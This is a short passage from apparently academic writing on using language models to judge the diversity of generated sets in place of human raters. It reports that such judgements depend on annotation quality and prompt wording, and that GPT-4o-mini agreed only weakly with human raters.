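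A language model can judge thousands of sets in place of the raters. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) compared diversity scores with such judgements, but Su and colleagues caution that the results depend on how well the model annotates and how its instructions are worded. GPT-4o-mini agreed only weakly with Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues' raters on single prompts, which supports this caution.
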